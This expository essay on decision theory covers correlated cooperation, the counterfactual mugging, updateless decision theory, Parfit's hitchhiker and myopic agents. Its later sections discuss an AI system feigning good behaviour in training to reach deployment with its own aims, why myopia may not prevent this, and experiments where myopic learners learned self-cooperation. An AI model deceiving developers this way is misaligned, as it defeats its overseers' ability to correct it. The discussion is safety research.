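If all three players keep what they have, their cakes are worth 3, 3 and 1 to them. If player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake, and player 3 with two vanilla cakes, the values are 5, 4 and 2, so everyone gains. But everyone also gains if player 2 gets both strawberry cakes and the other two get two vanilla cakes each, which gives values of 4, 8 and 2. Player 1 prefers the first division and player 2 the second. If player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, she can't work out how much vanilla to expect in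 return just from knowing that they reason alike, because player 2 has no strawberry cake and so can't send what she sent.

Fourny avoids having to define what counts as the same choice by assuming that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they did. His method removes every outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeats this with the remaining outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which rules out the outcomes in which one player gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Now cooperating guarantees 2, which rules out mutual defection.

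The same steps work in some asymmetric games. In one of Fourny's examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6. The first round leaves three outcomes, (5, 6), (6, 8) and (8, 5), and the second leaves only (6, 8). Fourny proves that a game never has more than one solution and that no other outcome is better for both players. However, some games have no solution, and the method excludes ties and random choices. It also uses only the order of the payoffs, so it can't determine what players should do when they predict each other imperfectly.

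Oesterheld instead suggests that the players all adopt a common goal, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each then does her part to maximise it, and "the same choice" means following the same compromise. He argues that the weights should be impartial, because players who favour themselves miss some mutually beneficial exchanges. But the scale of a person's utility is arbitrary. If player 2 values a strawberry cake at 400 and a vanilla cake at 100, her preferences are the same as before, but they count a hundred times as much in an unweighted sum.

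Treutlein agrees that players must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to leave no gains unrealised. But he objects to fixing the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale, since this can leave some players worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. He prefers to treat the problem as a negotiation. One well-known answer, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the players' gains. It favours the second division of the cakes, where the gains are 1, 5 and 1 and their product is 5, over the first, where the gains are 2, 1 and 1 and their product is 2.

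But nobody actually negotiates, so it isn't clear what the players' gains should be measured against. In a real negotiation, the natural baseline is what happens if talks fail. Treutlein considers using a Nash equilibrium, or the outcome if each player threatened the others to improve her bargaining position, and finds problems with both. He also shows that some players may be able to do better by leaving the general compromise and making one among themselves. Similar reasoners can cooperate in an asymmetric game only if they would also resolve these questions in similar ways.

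### Agents one will never meet

The most ambitious use of correlated choice involves agents too far apart to affect each other. Oesterheld argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations, and that some of their members think about such problems the way we do. He imagines someone whose only goal is to reduce suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by her values, or create something that distant agents with other goals would value at 100, such as a society rich in art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art may live in a fascinating world full of suffering and face the opposite choice. If they reason alike, each can take her generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too.

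This requires more than correlation. Unlike a selfish twin's copy, a distant agent can't affect how much money anyone here receives. It can help the suffering reducer only by reducing suffering where it lives, so even a perfect correlation gains her nothing unless she gives weight to suffering in places she will never see. If she does care about those places but follows CDT, her generosity gives her no reason to expect more help there. Committing in advance wouldn't help either, because distant agents aren't copies of her future self.

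Oesterheld thinks such reasoning matters less among people on Earth, because they usually know too much about each other. In his version of Hofstadter's game, a postal worker who predicts the answers almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. That leaves d close to zero, so she defects, but she has no such information about distant agents.

Correlation with any one distant agent is probably weak, and Oesterheld relies on there being very many of them. Even if 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us, a billion might remain who do. If our cooperation raises the probability that each of these cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

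Large numbers matter only if each act benefits many agents at once. If instead every agent has a private goal and each cooperator helps one other agent, chosen at random, a billion agents means more potential helpers, but each is proportionately less likely to pick any given agent. The expected benefit is still d times the value of being helped, as in a two-player game, and a weak correlation isn't enough unless helping requires very little sacrifice. The suffering reducer is in a better position, because anyone who reduces suffering anywhere serves her goal and that of everyone who shares it.

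Oesterheld adds that if the others' choices are mostly independent, cooperating isn't a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward. When a billion agents each independently become one percentage point more likely to cooperate, some extra cooperation is almost certain. But the same figures could describe a 1% chance that all billion switch together, perhaps because they all depend on the same argument. The expected number of extra cooperators is then still ten million, with a 99% chance that there are none.

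A more serious worry is that we may be correlated only with near-copies of ourselves. They would probably share our values, so we would gain nothing from compromising with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory, and there is no obvious reason why caring about art should change how someone reasons about correlation.

The reply doesn't need to show that the two correlations are equal. Suppose half of N agents want to reduce suffering and half want to promote art, and each can add 1 to its own goal or 100 to the other. Let d₁ be the suffering reducer's correlation with agents who share her goal, and d₂ her correlation with the rest. If she helps the other side, the expected change by her own values is

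−1 − (N/2)d₁ + 100(N/2)d₂.

The first term is her own sacrifice, the second is the sacrifice of the agents who share her goal and make the same choice, and the third is the help from the other side. When N is very large, her own sacrifice hardly matters, and she should help if d₂ is more than a hundredth of d₁, even if both correlations are tiny. But if she is correlated with her near-copies more than a hundred times as strongly as with anyone else, she should pursue her own goal.

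Treutlein's model has the same structure. An agent compares the help she expects from agents with other goals with what she loses when agents like her compromise, weighting each by how common she believes those agents are. If she is certain that everyone shares her goal, there is nothing to trade. Her gains can also shrink faster than her estimate of how common the other agents are. When value grows with the square root of the amount of a resource, halving that estimate cuts her gains to roughly a quarter, because each group expects less help and also gives less. The gains fall more slowly when value grows with the logarithm.

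Some distant agents might also be negatively correlated with us, so that our cooperation would be evidence against theirs. Oesterheld finds this implausible, because learning that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise our estimate of how many others do, and because evolution is unlikely to produce many agents who reason as we do and then do the opposite of what they conclude. An agent also couldn't gain by deliberately turning herself into someone who does the opposite of everyone else. If her choices were already correlated with the others', the others would be likely to make the same change, and if her choices weren't correlated with theirs, she could simply defect.

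Oesterheld also argues mathematically that not everyone in a large group can be the opposite of everyone else. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. He measures the relationship between two agents' choices by their covariance, which can't exceed 1/4 for a choice between two acts. The average covariance in a group of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large.

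But this limit applies to the average over all pairs, and the suffering reducer needs to know how her decisions correlate with those of agents who have other goals. Suppose the universe contained two equally large camps, and everyone in one always did the opposite of everyone in the other. The average covariance would be exactly at Oesterheld's lower limit, yet she would be perfectly negatively correlated with all the agents whose help she wanted. The case for cooperating with them therefore depends on his first argument, that agents with different goals are unlikely to reach systematically opposite conclusions about whether to cooperate.

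## Is acting on correlation the same as caring about branches that did not happen?

An agent who wants less suffering has a reason to help distant civilisations only if her choice is correlated with theirs and she cares about what happens where they live. Similar conditions apply to outcomes that chance has ruled out.

Vladimir Nesov posed the standard problem on the online forum LessWrong, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that she would have paid it $100 if asked on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the arrangement and asks her for the $100, though she will get nothing in return for paying.

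Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, if the predictor is never wrong, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov stipulates that the agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract to pay, and that she will never meet the predictor again, so paying can't earn her a reward in a later game. He also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every physically possible outcome happens somewhere, so she can't assume that many real versions of her are collecting $10,000.

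Here d is the strength of correlation between her choice and the forecast. Paying costs her $100 in the branch that happened and raises the expected prize on heads by $10,000d. She counts that prize at the branch weight w, so paying is better than refusing by

10,000wd − 100,

which is positive only if wd exceeds 0.01. With a perfect predictor, any w above 0.01 is enough. If she gives the two branches equal weight, the predictor has to be right just over 50.5% of the time. But if w is zero, refusing is better by $100 however good the predictor is. Correlation can't replace concern for the other branch, and concern can't replace correlation either, since with d = 0 her payment makes no difference to what happens on heads.

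*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on LessWrong, distinguishes the two conditions by when an agent would commit to paying. Suppose the predictor scans the agent, makes its forecast from the scan, and only later shows her the coin.

| When someone offers her the commitment | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | She commits | She commits |
| After the scan, before she sees the coin | She declines | She commits |
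| After she sees tails | She declines | She declines |

Under CDT, she has no reason to pay once she can no longer influence the forecast, while under EDT she has a reason until she learns how the coin landed. The theories disagree in the middle row because they treat correlation differently, and they agree in the last row because both discard the branch that didn't happen. All this assumes she is sure she isn't the predictor's simulation of herself. If she thinks she might be, she could have a causal reason to pay, as in the argument about simulated agents in Newcomb's problem.

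### When each side of the coin rewards the other

Two LessWrong contributors independently devised a variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which the prize goes to the person who pays. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks the agent for $100. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. If the coin lands heads and the predictor is perfect, she receives the following amounts.

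| What the agent receives on heads | She would pay on tails | She would refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| She pays on heads | $9,900 | −$100 |
| She refuses on heads | $10,000 | $0 |

Refusing is $100 better in each column, just as defecting is better in each column of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Here the other player is the agent herself, as she would have been if the coin had landed tails.

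Suppose she sees heads and gives tails no weight. Let d now be the strength of correlation between her choice on heads and her choice on tails. Paying is better by 10,000d − 100, so she should pay if d exceeds 0.01. This is the threshold from the previous section, the cost of cooperating divided by the gift. She is answering almost the same question in both cases, so the correlation will easily exceed it. An imperfect predictor raises the threshold only a little, to about 0.0102 if its forecast is 99% accurate and responds only to what she would do on tails.

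An agent who does care about the other branch has a further reason to pay. By paying on heads, she makes sure that she would receive $10,000 on tails, and she also becomes more likely, by d, to pay $100 there. With a perfect predictor, the full advantage of paying is

(10,000d − 100) + w(10,000 − 100d).

Paying requires d to exceed 0.01 if w is zero, and w to exceed 0.01 if d is zero. Either correlation or concern for the other branch can therefore be enough to justify paying in this problem, but paying in the counterfactual mugging requires both. An agent can consistently pay in the first problem and refuse in the counterfactual mugging, and under EDT she normally will. Under CDT, she refuses in both.

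### Acts, policies and known facts

The contributor who wrote up the problem concluded more generally that an agent should evaluate policies, not single acts. An agent who considers only the branch she is in refuses whether the coin lands heads or tails and always ends up with nothing, while one who pays either way always ends up with $9,900. Her heads self and her tails self observe different things, so they need not act alike, and if one chose to be selfish, the other couldn't persuade it to cooperate. She can be sure of the $9,900 only by choosing both acts together. The contributor considered evaluating single acts in general and making an exception for dilemmas like this one, but thought that would be unprincipled.

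A critic replied that correlation already explains why she should pay. If she pays on heads, she would almost certainly have paid on tails, and that gets her $10,000 in the real world. She doesn't have to care about her tails self, any more than a selfish twin has to care about her copy. The critic compared the coin to the colour of the walls in the twins' rooms. If one room were green and the other blue, we would still expect the twins to choose alike, because the colour doesn't affect their reasoning.

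In response, the contributor tried to state exactly what someone who ignores the other branch believes. Under Principle F, if an agent knows a fact before she decides, that fact must hold in every alternative she considers. In the counterfactual mugging she knows that the coin landed tails, so she compares paying on tails with refusing on tails, and refuses.

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Principle F requires her to hold heads fixed but doesn't determine what she should assume about her choice on tails. She refuses if she holds that choice fixed too, and pays if she lets it vary with her choice on heads. The contributor accepted that the argument for refusing needs a separate assumption that the two choices are independent. Principle F therefore constrains w but not d.

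The contributor later also conceded that an agent might know she will answer the same way on both sides without yet knowing which answer she will give, and then the $10,000 does depend on what she does. To fix this, the contributor suggested making the sides unequal, with a price of $100 on heads and $200 on tails. If she is consistent and pays $100, it no longer follows that she would pay $200, so perhaps she would have to think about policies after all.

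The change is probably too small to do this. Suppose the agent would pay any price up to some limit, which she thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10,000. If the coin lands tails and she pays $200, she would certainly have paid $100 on heads. If she refuses, her limit is below $200, and there is an even chance that it is above $100. So d is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, far above the threshold of 200/10,000 = 0.02. On heads, d is about 0.99 and the threshold is 0.01. So she pays whichever way the coin lands, even though she gives no weight to the other branch.

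The repair would work if the two prices led her to reason in unrelated ways, so that d fell below the threshold. An agent with w = 0 would then refuse on both sides and get nothing, although paying on both would have guaranteed her at least $9,800. Two strangers in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can lose out in the same way, and their loss doesn't prove that either should care about the other. The agent's case differs in that, before the toss, her two possible selves were a single person who would gladly have chosen for both.

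### The case for full weight

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), that earlier perspective determines what the agent should do. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines the agent as a program that chooses what to output for each input. Its output makes a difference wherever the world runs the program or contains something that reliably matches its output, such as a forecast. When the program receives an input, it still gives weight to possible worlds where it doesn't receive that input, and ignores only the worlds that its output can't affect.

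In the counterfactual mugging, the program's output for "tails" affects both branches, so both count. Dai concludes that the program should pay if paying makes a forecast of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With these prizes and w = 1, that margin is one percentage point. He relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to determine what depends on the output, so UDT also has the problem of counterpossibles.

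The difference from EDT is clearest in symbols. Let U be utility, o an observation, a an act, and E(U | …) the expected utility given whatever follows the bar.

EDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | o, a)
UDT 1.0: choose the a that maximises E(U | "do a on seeing o")
UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E(U | π)

An agent following EDT treats her observation as given. Under both versions of UDT, she uses the probabilities she had before she observed anything, but under the earlier version she still chooses one act at a time.

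The reference article on UDT explains why Dai replaced UDT 1.0 with UDT 1.1. An agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. She gets the money only if a simulation shows that she would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would have asked for $10 in that case, whatever she asks for now. Asking for $10 then has an expected value of $8 and asking for $20 has an expected value of $4, so under UDT 1.0 she may ask for $10. Under UDT 1.1, she compares whole policies and asks for $20 however the coin lands.

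Here, choosing a policy solves a coordination problem that remains after the agent has stopped updating. Choosing a policy while still updating achieves much less. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point with diagrams that show an agent's decision rule, or policy, as well as her decision. To act as she would ideally have committed herself to act, an agent must both choose a policy and stop updating on her observations. If she chooses a policy but keeps updating, it is hard to find a reasonable problem in which she acts differently from someone who chooses an act.

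The same analysis describes Yudkowsky and Soares's original definition of FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. The two parts are separable. In a twin dilemma the players observe nothing before they choose, so updatelessness makes no difference. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an updateless version of CDT that handles a blackmail problem correctly, but an agent who used it would still defect against her twin if she continued to hold the twin's act fixed.

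The main argument for full weight is consistency over time. An agent who refuses to pay on tails, but would have committed before the toss to paying, disagrees with her earlier self even though her tastes haven't changed. If she expects such games, she has a reason to bind herself in advance. A forewarned agent who will pay can even guarantee a profit by betting $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads she receives $10,000 and loses the bet, and on tails she wins the bet and pays $100, so she gains $4,950 either way. An agent who will refuse can't do this. But Nesov's agent gets no warning, so she can't place the bet.

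Similar problems arise without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

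Once Alice has seen a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents and saves her 75 cents in the branch where the card was high. If Bob understands her perfectly, she should hide it only if w exceeds 1/3. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging. The game also shows why full weight is attractive, because an agent with w = 0 can't keep a secret when revealing it would help her at that moment.

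Threats have the same structure. Suppose Alice says she will beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would take effort and gain her nothing, so under CDT she doesn't do it, and a thief who knows this has no reason to fear her. Under UDT, she carries it out if being that sort of person makes theft rare enough. She spends the effort in the branch where Bob stole and benefits in the branches where he didn't.

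### The case for no weight

Someone who refuses to pay on tails can agree that the policy of paying was worth $4,950 and that refusing would have cost her $10,000 had the coin landed heads. But it landed tails, and she cares about what actually happens. She didn't commit herself to paying beforehand, though she might well have if given the chance.

Defenders of UDT find this puzzling. After the toss, the agent knows everything she knew before it, and more. They ask why, if both selves care only about the real world, the less informed one would want to overrule the better informed one. A defender of updating can reply that the new information changes what is in her interest. Before the toss, the $100 was the price of a chance at $10,000. Now she knows that she didn't win, so paying would only lose her $100.

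Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, argues more generally that a good plan can contain acts that one shouldn't perform when the time comes. In a case of Ahmed's that he discusses, a predictor puts $100 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. A second box is empty. The agent chooses one box or both and then, before looking inside, bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. For every plan that includes a bet on "right", another plan pays $50 more whatever the predictor expected. Yet once she has chosen her boxes, she is almost sure that the prediction was right, so she bets on "right".

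She learns nothing relevant between the two steps, so new information can't explain the mismatch. Schwarz argues that she never controls both acts at once, and that scenarios she can't bring about are irrelevant to what she should do now. Likewise, the agent in the mugging controls what she does on tails but not the coin. This explains how a plan and an act can differ without either being irrational. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks that she does control the forecast, in the sense that matters for Newcomb's problem.

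The consistency argument also seems too weak to show that an agent should give full weight to branches that did not happen. An agent who expects to face muggings has a reason to change her future behaviour, but only for coins whose results she doesn't yet know. A discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) recommends becoming updateless only with respect to the probabilities one has when making the change. An agent who did this today would pay if the predictor tossed its coin tomorrow and it landed tails, but she would have no reason to start paying for today's coin if she already knew it had landed tails.

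Defenders of UDT answer that an agent can adopt a general policy before she has heard of any particular game. She can see then that paying in all games of this kind has the higher expected value, including games where the coin has already been tossed without her knowledge. That is a good answer for Nesov's mugging, but it is weaker if the result has always been obvious. Suppose the predictor tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Everyone who has seen the sky already had the information that makes paying a bad deal, so nobody was ever in a position to want the commitment.

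An agent that pays even then has to take the perspective of someone who knows less than any human ever has, and it isn't clear which probabilities such a person should have. *Embedded Agency* raises the related point that UDT makes sense only if an earlier self could foresee every possible situation.

Whether paying is the better policy can depend on the probabilities chosen. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second being, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Let z be the probability that an agent meets the second being, and 1 − z the probability that she meets the first. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − z), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000z, so paying is better only if z is below about 33%. Once an agent has met the first being, she can ignore the second under EDT, but under UDT she still has to count it. She can't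 determine z just from being asked to pay.

Giving zero weight to branches that did not happen also has an awkward consequence, which Dai describes in *Where do selfish values come from?*. His agent starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. She becomes selfish by learning where she is, and she refuses to pay the mugger. She also has a reason to stop this process, since her present values will be better served if her future self keeps them.

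She could freeze her values as they now are, or she could decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind them to an earlier point. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all. Dai doesn't claim to know which she should do. His example suggests that someone who thinks it arbitrary to ignore another branch may have to explain why favouring oneself isn't also arbitrary.

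An agent free to rewrite herself might not always keep UDT. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies conditions under which agents who maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of the theory. Even if she did keep UDT, that would show only that it is stable, and an agent who had never adopted it would need another reason to pay after the coin has landed.

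### Weights in between

An agent could instead give the other branch some weight w, less than the weight of 1 she gives her own. In Nesov's mugging this makes no difference unless w is very small, because the prize is a hundred times the price. It matters when the two amounts are close. If the prize were $101 and the price $100, a fully updateless agent would still pay a perfect predictor, but an agent with w below about 0.99 would refuse. One suggestion is to divide an agent's values into concern for others, which observations don't change, and concern for herself, which covers only the branch she finds herself in.

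Another proposal makes a branch's weight depend on how long ago it separated from the agent's own. A branch that split off at the latest chance event has weight r, one that split off at the event before that has weight r², and so on, where r is between 0 and 1. With r = 1/2, an agent pays a perfect predictor if the predictor's coin toss was one of the last six chance events, because 1/64 is above 0.01 and 1/128 is below it. But then six later tosses of an unrelated coin would be enough to change her mind. The proposal needs a rule for which events count, and any such rule seems likely to be arbitrary.

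Intermediate weights also leave the agent inconsistent over time. Suppose w is 0.5, the price is $100 and the prize is $150. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $25. After tails, paying is worth 0.5 × $150 − $100 = −$25, so the agent refuses. She disagrees with her earlier self in fewer cases than an agent with w = 0, but she still has a reason to bind herself in advance. Only a weight of 1 removes the disagreement. An intermediate weight is easier to defend as a description of what someone happens to care about than as a requirement of rationality.

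*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests how someone might care in this way without caring about unreal people. If paying the mugger is a way of cooperating with one's past self, w could measure how much loyalty the agent feels she owes to that self, who faced the gamble. Loyalty comes in degrees, and people seem to feel something like it when they pay a lost bet that nobody can enforce.

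### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the mugging, the agent can refuse without contradicting anything she knows. The coin landed tails, she keeps her $100, and the predictor would have given her nothing on heads. A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit works differently. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise, but is very good at predicting whether people will keep it and leaves behind anyone expected to break it. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the fare is $1,000. Once she is in the city and standing at a cash machine, should she pay?

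If the driver never makes mistakes, "I was rescued and I refuse to pay" describes something impossible. The driver predicted that her way of deciding would lead her to pay, and the same way of deciding would now have to lead her to refuse. Under Principle F, she still holds her rescue fixed while she considers refusing. The critic in the LessWrong exchange used this case to argue that the principle doesn't distinguish known facts that depend on the decision, such as her rescue, from those that don't, such as how the coin landed.

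An amended principle would hold fixed only the known facts that don't depend on the agent's decision. An agent who followed it and gave no weight to other branches would refuse the mugger, because the coin's landing tails doesn't depend on her decision. She would pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma if her two choices were sufficiently linked, and she would also pay the driver. Neither payment would be a sacrifice for someone who doesn't exist, because she herself receives the $10,000 and the rescue.

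Demski draws much the same distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent who ignores some of her information is better off in her actual situation. In mixed-upside cases, such as the counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to possible selves she no longer believes in, and its size depends on the probabilities she started with. He notes that one can build decision theories under which agents succeed in all-upside cases but don't pay the mugger, and he thinks it plausible that the two kinds of case call for different mechanisms. One of his readers described the contrast differently, saying that the person the mugger asks for money exists whatever she does, whereas in an all-upside case a different choice can mean that her present situation never arises.

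An imperfect driver makes the hitchhiker problem harder to classify. Suppose the driver rescues 99% of people who would pay and 1% of people who wouldn't. Before the ride, being someone who pays is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000. Once the agent is in the city, though, refusing is only a sign that the driver made a mistake. She has already been rescued, so keeping the fare leaves her $1,000 better off. She refuses under both CDT and EDT, and a driver who foresees this will usually leave her in the desert. Under FDT she pays, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a problem in which their theory earns more than CDT or EDT.

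Someone who defends updating can refuse to pay here, as with the mugger. She wishes she could have bound herself in the desert, but at the cash machine she has nothing left to gain by paying. The amended principle avoids this result because her rescue still depends partly on her decision, so it isn't held fixed. But the principle also applies to Bomb, where an agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box that the predictor put there because it expected her to take the other box. The bomb's presence depends on her decision just as the rescue does, so an agent who pays the driver for this reason should also take the box with the bomb.

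## Should an agent count only the outcomes of the present period?

An agent can disregard the future as well as the branches that chance has ruled out. A myopic agent has a discount factor δ of zero, so it gives no weight to anything after the present period. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, describes a game in which even a myopic agent might give something up now for more later.

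A program runs once in each period, and each run is a separate agent that collects its own reward. The agent can press a button to gain 1 point, but the agent in the next period then loses 10.

The damage from its own press comes too late to matter to a myopic agent. But the agent loses 10 points now if its predecessor pressed, and it doesn't yet know whether that happened. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent refrains. Pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p and refraining has one of −10q. Since d = p − q, pressing is better by

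1 − 10d.

A myopic EDT agent therefore refrains when d exceeds 0.1. Exact copies in the same situation either all refrain and get nothing or all press and get −9 each, so this is superrational cooperation between players at different times. A myopic CDT agent presses whatever d is, because it can't affect what its predecessor did.

An agent whose choice is uncorrelated with its predecessor's may still care about the next period. If it weights its successor's loss by δ, pressing is better by 1 − 10δ, so it refrains when δ exceeds 0.1. EDT and CDT agree about this agent because its choice causally affects its successor. Correlation and concern for the next period can also combine to make an agent refrain. If d and δ are each 0.06, neither is enough alone, but together they make pressing worse by about 0.2 points.

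### Telling correlation from concern for the future

An observer who saw only an agent in the middle of the sequence couldn't tell which reason it had for refraining, but the agents at the two ends behave differently.

| Agent's situation | Myopic, with d above 0.1 | Uncorrelated, with δ above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a predecessor and a successor | Refrains | Refrains |
| Knows it has no predecessor | Presses | Refrains |
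| Knows it has no successor | Refrains | Presses |

The myopic agent refrains because pressing would be bad news about its predecessor, which is not a concern if it has no predecessor. The discounting agent refrains to spare its successor, so it presses if it has no successor.

What the agents know about their positions can also affect how those in the middle act. Suppose each knows its number in the sequence and how the others reason. If they are myopic, the first presses. The second can work out that the first pressed, so it knows that it will lose 10 points anyway and that its own choice gives no further evidence about this. It therefore presses too. Each later agent can likewise work out that its predecessor pressed, so they all press. If the agents instead discount future outcomes, everyone except the last refrains, because a press takes 10 points from the successor whether or not the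 successor also presses.

An agent can know something about its position and still make a choice correlated with its predecessor's, as long as that knowledge doesn't reveal what the predecessor did. Suppose there are 11 exact copies, and each learns only whether it is the first. For any of the other ten, the chance that its predecessor was the first agent, who certainly pressed, is 1/10. Otherwise its predecessor was in the same situation and chose as it does. So d is 0.9, and all ten refrain. If they didn't know when the sequence began, telling them the date would make no difference. But if an agent sees the 10 points disappear before it chooses, d falls to zero and it presses.

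An updateless agent could refrain even if it knew its number, because it would give weight to positions it might have occupied but doesn't. This concern is closer to the branch weight than to correlation or patience.

### The hope of making AI systems myopic

Developers train many AI systems on episodes, each a self-contained attempt at a task, and reinforce the behavior that earns high reward. Some safety researchers worry that a system could behave well during training just so that it reaches deployment with its own aims intact. Such deception gives up reward now for more later, so a myopic system, which cares only about the present episode, should have no reason for it. A myopic system that imitates a human would also never imitate badly now to make its later task easier.

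In the button game, refraining represents deception, so a designer would want an agent that always presses. Correlation makes this harder to guarantee, because setting δ to zero isn't enough. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests two benefits that might correspond to the 10 points. An agent's predecessors may have preserved it by deceiving the developers, who would otherwise have changed it drastically. They may also have improved its small chance of being deployed, which could be worth a great deal to it.

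However, if an agent already knows that it exists, or that its developers have deployed it, deceiving anyone gives it no further evidence of those facts. The essay illustrates this with two buttons. One ends the game and gives the agent 1 point. The other costs the agent 1 point and gives 10 to its predecessor, which may have simulated the agent to decide whether to let it exist. If the agent is sure that it is real, the first button leaves it 2 points better off. It has a reason to press the second only if it thinks it might be the simulation, or gives weight to the branch in which it never came into existence.

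The danger also depends on episodes affecting one another. If they were completely isolated, no predecessor could make the agent worse off, and d would be irrelevant. The button is designed to break that isolation and expose behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden.

A more basic limitation is that a myopic agent can have any goal for the present period. If its goal is to leave the button alone, it refrains even though d and δ are both zero. Every possible sequence of acts fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. The essay considers goals such as "do well in training" unlikely in practice, because they seem more complicated than the tasks developers set.

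### Programs that learn to cooperate with themselves

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs with δ = 0 really ignore the future. Each program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice, which it could not see.

| Reward in this round | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
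| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 and adds 1 to the reward in the next round. An agent therefore has enough reason to cooperate if either d or δ is above 1/2, and smaller values of both can be enough together. A program that learned only how its acts affect the present reward would defect.

The simplest training method made an act more likely if a high reward followed it in the same round. Programs trained this way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each still had a δ of zero.

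Part of the explanation is that selection between learners can favour behaviour that increases reward over several rounds. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round and depended only on that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favoured cooperation because it was correlated with higher reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward.

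They tested each explanation separately. When they replaced population-based training with a method that maximised total reward over an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. To test correlation, they used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the reward from each act and usually chooses the act with the higher estimate. They set δ to zero, made one choice in ten random and left out selection between learners. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80–90% of the time.

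A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Random choices match the favoured act half the time, so the program takes its favoured act in 95% of rounds. Suppose it favoured cooperation for half its history and defection for the other half, in long stretches. Then 90.5% of the rounds where it cooperated followed a round of cooperation, compared with 9.5% of the rounds where it defected, so d is 0.81. Its average reward is about −0.10 when it cooperates and −0.41 when it defects, so cooperating looks better. If it had tossed a coin in every round, the averages would have been −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

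The program's estimates mix the effect of an act with whatever usually accompanies the act, as in naive EDT. This happens even though the program has no model of its past self. So if the learning process rewards correlation, designers can't rule out evidential behaviour by giving a system causal aims.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that each receives the benefits of another's earlier choice. Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to its level under simple training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every round. Swapping works here because cooperating helps a competitor. It would be less reliable if the learners were exact copies of one another and reasoned about each other, because the previous learner in each environment would probably have made the same choice.

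Context swapping also failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service scored on how well it predicted which articles users would click on. Users with narrower interests are easier to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service, and context swapping did little to prevent them.

One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* was more hopeful about current training methods. Training that reinforces individual acts rewards defection in games like these, so a reward-seeking system trained in similar games should learn not to collude with other instances. This is a reason to include such games in training. However, changing the training method, for example by adding selection between whole policies, could remove this protection even if the rewards stayed the same.

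### Not knowing which period it is

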